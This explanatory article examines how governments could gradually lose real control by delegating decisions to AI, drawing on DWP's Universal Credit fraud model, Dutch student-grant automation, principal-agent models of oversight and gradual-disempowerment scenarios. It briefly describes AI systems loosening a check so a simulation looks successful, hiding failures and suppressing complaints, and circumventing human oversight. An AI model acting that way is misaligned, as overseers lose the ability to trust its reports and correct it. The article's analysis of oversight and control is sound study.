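# Gradual loss of societal control through institutional delegation to AI systems

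## What it means for an institution to delegate a decision and keep control of it

Gradual loss of societal control through institutional delegation is the possibility that governments and other public institutions hand so many decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) that people stay formally in charge but can no longer direct what those institutions do. This could happen without a takeover or bad faith. Each transfer may save money or time, and may even produce better decisions, but the worry is about their combined effect. Some researchers expect people to lose influence over society gradually as AI replaces them in its institutions, and call this gradual disempowerment. Whether the worry is justified depends on what an institution must do to keep control of a decision it delegates, and even one small decision raises most of the problems.

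People in the United Kingdom who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit for people on low incomes, have to wait for their first payment. Those who cannot wait may ask for an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025, or roughly £570 each, according to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). Some applicants are fraudsters, so a person or a system has to check each request, and has to decide quickly because honest applicants have bills to pay.

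### One decision under four arrangements

In the oldest arrangement, an official decides alone. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public description of the software that came later, every claimant once had to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying any advance. This arrangement already involves delegation, which means giving another body or system the power to make or shape a decision while remaining responsible for it. The principal delegates the power, and the agent acts for the principal. Parliament is principal to the minister, and the minister to the department's staff. The official's mandate is the written objective and limits that come with the power, which here are the rules on who may have an advance and how much. A supervisor who reads the files and queries unusual ones exercises oversight, which means watching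 a delegate's decisions with the power to question, correct or stop them. A minister who reserves the right to reverse or direct the official's decision also has an override power.

None of this guarantees much control. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials awarded student grants before computers were used. The officials guessed at the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Superiors signed off on the decisions, but the legislature had only loose control over who received grants and how much they got.

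In the second arrangement, software advises. DWP now uses a model to score requests for advances by their risk of fraud. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the score or know that the model sent the case. Hiding the score gives some protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The queue also includes cases from a random control group, which lets the department measure the model's performance. The model finds fraud risk about three times as well as random selection does.

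By the early 1980s, the Dutch grants office had gradually reached a third arrangement, in which software decides and an official signs. The first computers stored information and printed letters, but each automated step forced the office to standardise the step before it, until officials had little left to judge. They were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer had decided.

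*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss can always overrule her subordinate, but she does so only when she has learned enough about the options to know which she prefers. Otherwise, as long as the two want roughly similar things, her best move is to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blind could leave her with something worse. The more overloaded she is, the less time she has to learn about the options, and the more often she will rubber-stamp proposals. An official with sixty files to sign before lunch is in the same position, whether a junior clerk or a computer prepared them.

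The starkest examples come from war. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing Human Rights Watch among others, describes officers who took as little as twenty seconds to approve the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems, mainly checking a demographic characteristic. Real authority can also shift to the system under the second arrangement, where the official seems to have more discretion. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's work to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still give final approval.

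In the fourth arrangement, software decides each case without an official's signature, and people see only totals. After a new Dutch law spelled out the assessment of student grants in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, headed *Use of computers*, allows a benefit decision to be made by an official or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The minister keeps formal authority either way. According to an article in the legal magazine Counsel, the section presumes human responsibility for the computer, and a lack of human oversight may make the delegation unlawful.

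DWP says that a human makes every payment decision on advances, but the same document compares the waiting time for flagged requests with that for requests "approved automatically". The most likely reading is that officials review the requests sent to them by the model, the control group or some other fraud check, and that the rest are approved without human review. The process would then combine two arrangements, with software advising on the suspicious requests and deciding the others. People whose requests are approved automatically have no reason to complain, and the taxpayers who bear the loss from any wrong approvals see those cases only as a total.

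Newer statements need the same care. In October 2026 the department said in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of a model that picks claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. These statements can both be true, but they are about who decides a claim and don't establish who has real authority over which claimants are reviewed.

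Totals can show a good deal about how a model treats different groups. DWP compared how often the model flagged each group with how often officials rejected the flagged requests. The model had flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but officials rejected flagged requests from both groups at an equivalent rate. It had also flagged some age groups more often, and its flags for them were right less often. The department decided to retrain the model. But it could measure only age among the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions. Nobody could tell from these totals whether the model treated ethnic minorities differently.

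### Answering for the decision

Oversight lets a principal step in, whereas accountability makes an actor answer for its decisions. The standard account, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* gives much the same three steps as the usual breakdown. For example, when a refused claimant appeals, the department gives its reasons, the tribunal questions them and rules, and the department may have to pay.

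The forum that holds a decision-maker to account can be different from the principal that delegated the decision. In South Africa, a think tank and a campaign group challenged the automated vetting of applicants for the Social Relief of Distress grant in court, and the High Court found the system unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed, and in August 2026 the case was still waiting for the Supreme Court of Appeal, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

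Bovens argues that the third part is essential because, without possible consequences, the actor is only providing information. He also argues that publishing documents is not enough, because it does not put the actor in front of any particular forum. DWP's public description of the advances model, for example, gives readers some information but does not let them question the department. It marks seventeen fields as withheld, including how often the department uses the model and what data went into building it.

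Consequences are also the hardest part to apply to software. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a scientist who knowingly loosens a check so that a simulation looks successful. Knowing that this could damage their future restrains the scientist beforehand. When an AI system does the same, the institution's response takes place outside the system and never reaches the process that chose the action. The consequences therefore have to fall on a person, perhaps the official who runs the software or the minister above them, and it is hard to justify punishing someone who had no real authority over the outcome.

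### Four kinds of software

The word "software" has so far covered systems that fail in different ways. The Dutch grants computer ran on fixed rules written by people. Law in if/then form translates easily into such rules, but somebody still has to decide what the vague terms mean. Bovens and Zouridis argue that this discretion passed from officials to the system designers. When the designers turned the rules on students' travel expenses into code, an administrative court rejected their interpretation, which it could do because they had written a definite rule.

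The advances model is a machine-learning model that learned from the outcomes of past requests to estimate the probability that a new one is fraudulent. Nobody wrote the rule it follows, so the department judges it mostly by its results, using control groups and statistics. A language model produces text in response to written instructions. It could summarise a claimant's file or draft the refusal letter, but an official who reads only the summary may never learn what it left out.

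An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and takes actions itself. In an example from *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a generative system can suggest a travel itinerary, while an agent also makes the bookings. The paper quotes Singapore's official framework of January 2026, which says there is no consensus on what an agent is but lists common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps towards a user's goal. In a benefits office, an agent might request a claimant's bank records, compare them with the claim and release the money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that recommending an action and executing it are different responsibilities, because permission to act directly removes a chance to review the action first.

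An AI agent is an agent in the economists' sense only if somebody has delegated something to it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes this a formal condition. An agent counts as delegated when a mandate is in force under which the principal transfers a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act, and retains the authority recorded in the mandate. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the economists' terms apply well to AI, but their assumption that the agent has interests of its own does not. An AI system may instead have acquired dispositions that diverge from what the principal wants, and a manager cannot check its understanding in conversation as with a human subordinate. The number of agents also matters, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the question of how many one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue.

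### When control is lost

An institution has lost control of a decision when, in practice, it can no longer notice, understand, correct or withdraw what it delegated, even if it still has the legal authority to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists what reviewers need for such control: adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse or stop an action.

For the advance, noticing means finding out that the model flags the wrong people or lets fraud through, which the control group helps to reveal. Understanding means knowing why, at least well enough to tell a fault in the model from a change in who is applying. Correcting means paying the claimant the department wrongly refused and repairing the model. Withdrawing means switching the model off and doing the job some other way.

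The gap between formal and real authority can be widest when an institution considers withdrawing a delegation. A minister could end the use of the model with a memo, but the old method was an appointment for everybody, and DWP already calls checking everybody inefficient at present numbers. The Dutch office kept only a few of its old-style officials, all in the department for objections and appeals. An institution that has lost the staff who could do the work by hand still has the right to withdraw, but it may never be willing to accept the consequences.

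An institution can fail one of these tests without failing the others. A ministry that does not understand a system may still be able to stop using it. But if the ministry does not notice problems, it will not use its other powers, even if it still has them. Failing one test weakens control without ending it, and how serious the failure is depends largely on how long it would take to fix.

It also matters whose control is at stake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is relative, so one group can have it while another has lost it, and that people can lose it to AI far below the level of superintelligence. The Dutch officials lost nearly all their discretion to a fairly simple computer, but the legislature arguably gained control, since its rules now applied to every student in the same way. The fear about delegation is that the public principals, meaning legislatures,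 ministers and the citizens behind them, will lose control, so an official's loss is evidence for that fear only if these principals lose some control too.

Writers on AI also use "loss of control" for other things, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared published definitions and found no common one. The most useful distinction is from the International AI Safety Report, as described in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). It separates active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly contrasts a quick, overt takeover with a slow build-up of weaknesses that eventually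 reaches a trigger point.

Institutional delegation is a passive, slow loss of control, while an AI seizing power is an active one. A person using AI to seize power is a third case. The systems may do exactly what that person orders, so the person passes all four tests while everyone else has lost control. These dangers can make one another worse, since an institution that has stopped checking is presumably easier to capture, but they require different evidence and remedies.

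### The kinds of evidence

There are several kinds of evidence on passive loss, each with a characteristic weakness. Formal models show exactly how authority can slip from principal to agent, but only under their assumptions. Aghion and Tirole's model, for instance, assumes that each party learns either everything about the options or nothing. Scenario arguments address the long run, so nobody can test them yet. Central banks and regulators provide decades of evidence on real delegation, but to human agents, who work at human speed and can lose their jobs. Official inquiries can obtain internal documents and testimony, but governments usually open them after a serious failure, so they reveal little about how often delegation succeeds. Experiments can isolate a cause, but typically in short sessions with little at stake. Field studies follow real officials, but only in the few offices that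 admit researchers. Statutes and judgments establish what ought to happen, which may differ from what does. Government records have the broadest coverage, but they contain only what departments have chosen to disclose.

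## Formal models: how control can pass to an agent that keeps getting better

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss decides how much time to spend studying her options. The better her subordinate gets, the less time she has reason to spend studying them. Control can therefore pass to the subordinate through a series of choices that are each correct.

### How much checking is worth doing

In a simplified version of the model, the head of a benefits office has to choose among several ways of handling a new kind of claim, and the best of them is worth 1 to her. She learns which one it is with probability E. She can raise E by working harder, but the effort lowers her payoff by E²/2, so each equal increase in E takes more effort than the last. Her agent, which may be a person or a system, finds an option to propose with probability e. The agent's preferences differ from hers, so its choice is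 worth only a share a of her own. If she learns which option is best, she picks it. Otherwise, she approves whatever the agent proposes. If the agent has nothing to propose either, the office does nothing and she gets 0.

Her expected payoff is E + (1 − E)ae − E²/2. Without checking, she still expects ae from the agent, so learning the best option gains her only 1 − ae. Effort reduces her payoff by E at the margin, so her best choice is E = 1 − ae. The agent has real authority when it has a proposal and she has not learned enough to overrule it, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

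| Situation | e | a | Her checking (E) | Agent's real authority | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0 | – | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Weak agent | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Strong agent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Strong agent, a falls, she doesn't notice | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Strong agent, a falls, she notices | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.54 |

As the agent improves from e = 0.3 to e = 0.9, her checking drops from 0.73 to 0.19 and the agent's real authority grows ninefold. Her payoff also rises, from 0.54 to 0.83. Nobody has deceived her, she has made no mistake, and an auditor would have to agree with her choices at every stage.

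Aghion and Tirole hold a fixed, but the principal is at risk if it falls. Suppose the strong agent's choices drift away from what she wants, so that a falls to 0.3, and she carries on as before. Her payoff is then 0.39, less than the 0.50 she could have had with no agent at all. With the weak agent, the same drift would have reduced her payoff only from 0.54 to 0.49. In both cases her loss equals the fall in a multiplied by the agent's real authority, so real authority also measures how exposed she is to a change she hasn't seen. She is also less likely to notice the drift in the strong agent, because she now studies the options herself about one time in five, down from nearly three times in four when the agent was weak.

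If she does notice, she can go back to checking at 0.73 and recover to 0.54. This assumes that the cost of checking hasn't changed. If her office has lost some of its skill in the meantime and the cost has doubled, to E², her best response gets her only 0.40. Dismissing the agent would leave her with 0.25, so she would be better off keeping it, even though she would know it had drifted and have every right to remove it.

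Several ordinary features of government reduce checking further. One is overload: if the principal's cost of effort depends on the total checking she does across m identical agents, her best level for each is (1 − ae)/m, so with ten weak agents she checks each one at 0.07. Urgency has a similar effect in Aghion and Tirole's analysis. When delay would do a lot of harm and she trusts the agent enough, she approves without looking at all. They also consider several principals who split the benefit of a good decision. Each has less reason to check, and with effort costs like those above, total checking falls.

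The principal might instead let the agent act first and keep a right to reverse the decision. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation and give the example of a president whom the legislature can remove only by impeachment. The principal steps in only when the stakes outweigh the burden of reversal, so more bad decisions stand as reversal gets harder.

### When review stops paying

Much oversight is a simpler job than choosing among options. A reviewer takes a finished decision and looks for a mistake. Reviewing a case pays only if

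error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of the check.

Suppose each wrong decision in an office costs $1,000, reviewers catch half of the wrong decisions they look at, and each check costs $5. At an error rate of 4%, a check saves $20 on average, so it is worth doing. At 1%, it saves $5 on average, which equals its cost. Below 1%, a manager who wants to spend public money well should stop checking.

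But the office also used the checks to measure its error rate. Suppose the software's error rate falls to 0.8%, the office closes its review team, and the rate then climbs to 5% because the mix of claimants has changed. Each check would now save $25, but the office no longer measures the rate and still believes it is 0.8%. At a million cases a year, its errors have risen from 8,000 to 50,000 and its annual loss from $8 million to $50 million.

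A random sample solves most of this problem. Checking 10,000 random cases costs $50,000, compared with $5 million for checking all of them. At an error rate of 0.8%, the sample contains about 80 errors, and the reviewers find about 40. At 5%, they find about 250, too many to be chance. Correcting the 40 errors saves about $40,000, so the net cost of measuring the error rate is about $10,000 a year. The random control group in DWP's advances model serves the same purpose.

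To interpret the sample, however, the office has to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. If the errors become subtler and the detection rate drops to 10%, an error rate of 5% produces about 50 finds, which the office could easily mistake for the old 40. It can guard against this by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. Smaller offices also have to check a larger share of their cases, because a sample's precision depends mainly on how many cases it contains, and its share of the total matters only when that share is large. An office with only 10,000 cases a year would have to check at least half of them to get the same precision.

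*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether reviewers stop checking at the break-even point, using an AI model that reviewed another AI's drafts. Its instructions assigned values to its time and to missed errors, so that checking every line was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that rate. This was a poor policy even under the values it was given, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. The test involved no people, who may well switch less sharply.

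To save money, offices may review only the cases that an AI flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the main US food benefit. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review raised that number to 25. Even if the AI flagged every error it could detect, some gap would remain, because there are types of error it cannot detect, and ordinary review can find some of those in unflagged cases.

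A cleverer scheme adjusts the amount of review as results come in. The procedures in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) use a confidence score for each decision and the results of past audits to choose which decisions a person should see. They aim to keep the share of errors that get through below a chosen target with as little review as possible, and the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the errors in response to the audits. But the guarantee counts an error as dealt with once somebody has audited the decision, so reviewers who miss half of the errors in the decisions they audit would let through more errors than the target allows.

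### Waiting for complaints

An office that has stopped looking for errors can still wait for people to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gave these two approaches the names political scientists still use. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for trouble by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to watch an agency, such as access to information and a right to challenge its decisions in court, and then respond to complaints.

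Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. McCubbins points out in *Abdication or Delegation?* that alarms save legislators time, and that a complaint shows somebody cares about the problem, so fixing it wins credit with voters. A patrol may turn up faults that no voter minds. McCubbins and Schwartz reached an optimistic conclusion. As Magazinnik summarises it in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture course at MIT, the bureaucracy is highly accountable to Congress. On this view, a legislature that seems to ignore its agencies may have them well under control.

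If Congress never punishes an agency, Congress may have no influence over it, or the agency may be so afraid of punishment that it never steps out of line. An outside observer can't tell which is true. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) credits this point to the political scientists Weingast and Moran. Fear of punishment is a weaker explanation when the agent is software, because a threat doesn't frighten a model, although it may frighten the official who runs it or the company that sells it.

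Complaints are also a biased measure of errors. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, compare the people served by a bureaucracy to students, who complain about a grade that is too low but not about one that is too high. Suppose the office with a million cases makes 4,000 wrongful refusals and 4,000 wrongful payments a year, and a tenth of the people wrongly refused complain, so it receives 400 justified complaints. Somebody then makes the software more generous, which halves the wrongful refusals and triples the wrongful payments. A minister who relied on complaints would think the department had improved, because they fall to 200, even though total errors rise from 8,000 to 14,000.

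Complaints can also fail by being too frequent. Cameron and Gordon discuss work on American courts in which a dissenting judge alerts a higher court to a bad ruling. A judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the higher court stops paying attention. Complaints therefore work best when they are fairly rare and come from people who can recognise an error. They cannot replace the random sample, which includes people who are satisfied or stay silent, but they may reveal a kind of harm that the reviewers had not thought to look for.

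Alarms also need preparation. McCubbins notes that the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to announce when they are considering a new policy, take comments, and link their decisions to the evidence. This gives affected groups a chance to object before the policy takes effect. If an office changes a model's settings without telling anyone, those groups cannot object in advance and may learn of the change only from its effects.

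### What legislatures choose to hand over

Epstein and O'Halloran also asked which decisions a legislature delegates. They compare the choice to a firm deciding whether to make a part itself or buy it. Writing detailed laws takes time and expertise, and members of Congress trade favours while doing it. Delegating avoids both the work and the favour-trading, but the agency may pursue its own aims. They argue that Congress picks the mixture that best serves its members' chances of re-election. It delegates airline safety because voters don't reward safe flights but are furious about crashes. It writes tax law in great detail because that lets members give valuable tax breaks to organised groups.

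They tested the theory on 257 important US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law, they took the share of major provisions that gave discretion to the executive and reduced it according to how many of fourteen kinds of constraint the law contained, such as time limits, reporting duties and appeals. A law that delegates power in a quarter of its major provisions and contains seven of the fourteen constraints scores 0.25 − (7/14 × 0.25), or about 0.13. The average score was 0.18 on a scale from zero to one. Scores were about 0.04 lower when the president's party did not control both chambers of Congress, and higher for laws on complex subjects.

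Over those decades, the share of provisions that delegated power stayed roughly constant while the constraints increased, so discretion fell overall. This is some evidence against a one-way loss of control. Epstein and O'Halloran conclude that delegation regulates itself, because legislators take power back when it suits them. But their index measures formal authority, meaning what the statutes permit. An agency, or a computer inside it, could gain a great deal of real authority over the same period without any change in the score.

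*Delegating Powers* (1999) also contains a less reassuring argument. Congress delegates the subjects it handles worst, and legislators who lacked the time, knowledge or political will to decide a question are unlikely to have them when overseeing someone else's decision. Oversight should therefore tend to be weakest where Congress has delegated most. The same will probably be true of ministries if they choose what to automate for similar reasons, starting with the work they have too few people or too little expertise to do.

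Taking power back can also be harder than giving it away. To overturn an agency's decision, Congress normally needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. McCubbins observes that an agency can sometimes protect itself by pleasing only the House, the Senate or the president. Sometimes legislators want this barrier. Giving a central bank control of interest rates, for example, can make a promise of low inflation more believable. More often the barrier is a side effect, and an agency can move some distance away from what legislators originally intended before enough people agree to stop it.

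### Where AI breaks the assumptions

All these theories were written about people and organisations. McCubbins says that delegation hurts a principal when three conditions hold together: the agent can act without asking first, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective check afterwards. An AI system may have no interests of its own, which might seem to rule out the conflict of interests and make the system a safe agent.

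*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) treats delegation to an AI agent as a principal–agent problem. Instructions have gaps whoever receives them, and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. In the simplified model, *a* is the value to the principal of what the agent picks. It can be low because the agent is selfish or because somebody trained the system on the wrong target. For instance, an office that wants to find fraudulent claims might have a system trained on which claims officials rejected in the past. The loss is the same either way. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a standard American restatement of agency law, which explains imperfect control by noting that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands", and AI systems don't execute commands perfectly either.

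The lack of interests does mean that an office should check a piece of software more than it would check an equally good official. In Aghion and Tirole's full model the agent chooses e, and a human agent who expects the boss to overrule him puts in less effort. A boss can therefore gain by checking less, and Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run organisations always keep their managers somewhat overloaded, so that subordinates believe they won't interfere. Magazinnik describes a related model by Gailmard and Patty, in which officials bother to become experts only if they get discretion in return. Neither argument for leaving an expert alone applies to software, because it doesn't put in less effort when a manager overrules it or need discretion as a reward for learning.

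Principals also lose some ways of influencing an agent when that agent is an AI model. A large enough bonus can make a human agent recommend what the principal wants, but nobody can pay a model. The money goes to the supplier, whose interests may include selling more of the product. Human agents also sometimes speak up when an instruction makes no sense, though they do so less when the boss far outranks them. Aviation researchers call this gap in rank the authority gradient, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that something similar may happen with AI.

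A bigger difference is that an office can run the same model on every case. If one of two hundred officials misunderstands a rule, about one case in two hundred is at risk, and colleagues who understand the rule may notice. If the model applies the rule wrongly, the mistake affects everyone the rule covers. Suppose the model mishandles a rare type of claimant who makes up one in 5,000 of the office's million cases. All 200 of these claimants get the wrong decision, but the overall error rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points. The random sample of 10,000 would contain about two of them, and if reviewers detect 50% of the errors they examine, there is more than a one-in-three chance that they find neither. Oversight of software therefore needs checks aimed at small groups as well as an overall sample. But one repair fixes the fault for everyone, whereas retraining two hundred officials is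 slow and never quite complete.

Copying also weakens the old remedy of having opposing advocates check each other. *Behavioural feasible set* cites work by Dewatripont and Tirole on advocates, who each select facts that favour their side but keep one another in check because the losing side can appeal. Unlike two lawyers, who have different clients and different blind spots, two copies of one model may have the same blind spots, so a second copy's approval of the first one's decision adds less assurance than a second official's would.

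Finally, the agent can change while the principal's opinion of it stays the same. The head of the office reduced her checking because of the software's track record, but a new version may have different values of e and a from the day it arrives. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* treats an agent as something that keeps adapting after it receives authority. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) responds with a policy that keeps adjusting an AI's authority as evidence arrives. This is sensible, but it works only if evidence keeps arriving, and an office that has stopped reviewing cases gets very little.

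An office can test a new version before adopting it by running it on last year's files and comparing the answers. This will expose many faults, but not those that appear only with new kinds of claimant, so after the change the office also has to sample live cases. To notice that the error rate has doubled from 0.8% to 1.6%, it might check 2,500 cases after each update, expecting to find about 40 errors instead of 20. With monthly updates this costs $150,000 a year, which an office with a million cases can easily afford. An office with 10,000 cases a year decides only about 830 a month, so even if it checked every one, the next update would arrive before it had checked enough cases to judge the last.

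## Scenario arguments: whether delegation to AI could add up to permanent loss of control

When an office cannot judge its newest software update, people outside the office can still solve the problem. A minister can order a return to the old version, a court can strike the system down, and voters can remove the minister. This outside pressure is an assumption of the formal models. Scenario arguments are about whether that pressure would last if AI did most of the work of government and most of the work in the economy that funds it.

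Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over society even if no AI system ever tried to seize power, because the economy, culture and the state would each stop depending on people. Applied to the state, the argument has six steps:

1. States serve their people partly because people control them openly, by voting for instance, and partly because states need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
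2. AI will be able to do much of this work, and governments will have strong reasons to let it.
3. A state that needs its people less has less reason to serve them. Elections and oversight bodies survive, but have less effect on what the state does.
4. Where a state already has incentives to do things that are bad for people, AI makes it better at doing them.
5. The economy and culture drift in the same way, so people cannot rely on either to correct the state.
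6. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and unable to reverse this.

The first five steps could all be true without the sixth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if humanity has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of getting it back. Delegation alone doesn't meet that test, because people may still have effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

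### Why a state might stop needing its people

Good government may depend less on voting than people think, and more on the state's need for its citizens' work and cooperation. Citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues point out that states had reason to build schools and extend political rights when they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Most tax collection works only because most people pay without resisting.

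AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, most of its tax revenue will come from the profits they generate, and the government will have less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or productive. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the number of people whose obedience a ruler needs, and might let the ruler stop a protest before it grew. AI systems that draft and interpret laws could make the law too complicated for anyone to use without AI help.

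Governments would have respectable reasons for each step. Rival states might get ahead of a government that held back. Software is also cheaper than staff, and it doesn't take bribes or build a power base. Early results could look excellent, with less crime and better services. Politicians would still pass laws, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and how to interpret existing law. An oversight board could still review the results, probably with the help of more AI. Politicians and the board would keep formal authority over the whole government, but real authority could move to the AI systems.

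The third step looks weaker than the second. Retired people mostly don't work or fight, and in many rich countries they receive more from the state than they currently pay in. Governments still treat them rather well, largely because they vote. So open control can apparently work even when the state depends little on the people exercising it. A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners live under institutions that developed around people the state did need, and that no democracy has ever consisted of pensioners alone. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that the effect of dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. That is fair, but it also means that nobody has measured how large that effect is.

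The first step assumes that states serve people reasonably well now. Kulveit and colleagues call today's societal systems "fairly aligned" with what people want, though not completely or in every case. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 US policy questions and found that average citizens had little influence after accounting for the wishes of the rich and of interest groups. Critics replied that average and rich Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. If Gilens and Page are right, votes alone never had much effect on policy. This supports the idea that something other than votes keeps states serving people, but it also means that citizens have less control to lose.

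### What oil states show

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their taxpayers. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as an existing example of states that depend less on their citizens. They argue that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that the government can spend its income on keeping elites and the army loyal. Profits from AI might have the same effect.

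The statistical evidence on oil is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as their resource income grew. Many oil states were autocracies before they found oil. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it still is one. Oil money most likely helps rulers who already face weak checks and does much less damage where the checks are strong.

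This is only partly reassuring for established democracies. Oil revenue reduces a state's need for taxpayers, but not its need for other people. Norway still needs Norwegians to run its courts and its army, and the Gulf monarchies need workers, even if many of them come from abroad. AI might reduce a state's need for taxpayers, clerks and soldiers within the same few decades, which has not happened in any oil state.

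In another way, the comparison with oil states is too pessimistic, or at least focuses on the wrong risk. An oil field stays where it is, and a government can nationalise it, but profits from AI would go first to companies, many of them foreign. A country without a large AI company could lose the tax revenue from its citizens' wages and receive no rent in exchange. Unlike the government of a rich oil state, its government would be short of money and dependent on foreign suppliers, which is also a loss of control.

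Kulveit and colleagues object that the obvious remedy, taxing the profits and sharing them out, would give the state economic leverage over its citizens. People who once funded the state would depend on its payments, at a time when it needed their cooperation less. The seriousness of this problem presumably depends on the form of the payments, because a minister can threaten to cut a discretionary allowance much more easily than a legal entitlement that functioning courts enforce.

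### Other routes to the same place

The best-known earlier version of the argument, *What Failure Looks Like* (Christiano, 2019), does not require any change in what states depend on. It argues that AI would make society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, while the goals people care about are often hard to measure. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime and complaints, at first by preventing crime and later by hiding failures and discouraging people from reporting them. By the time people understood what had happened, they might no longer be able to reason or organise well enough to correct it. The minister who relies on complaints has the same problem, except that here the system being judged has learned to influence the complaints.

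*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an erosion of control in which society hands over decisions until the automated systems are indispensable. Each transfer can be sensible, but together they become very hard to undo. Kasirzadeh's scenario is about damage more than dependence. As Jedlička explains in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Kasirzadeh expects many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, economic disruption and violations of rights, to wear down society's resilience until a shock causes it to collapse. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, by contrast, public services might keep running well throughout.

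*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to explain why institutions would not stop delegating to AI. Its scenario assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. AI systems that compete for attention keep pushing visible crises to the top of the agenda. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so institutions bypass it, and each time they lose some of their capacity for judgement. For instance, an economist who could forecast a systemic risk leaves an agency where emergencies keep interrupting the work. Delegating more then becomes the sensible choice, and the cycle repeats. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep pursuing the values people originally gave them, and the institution gradually loses the ability to notice that these values are out of date.

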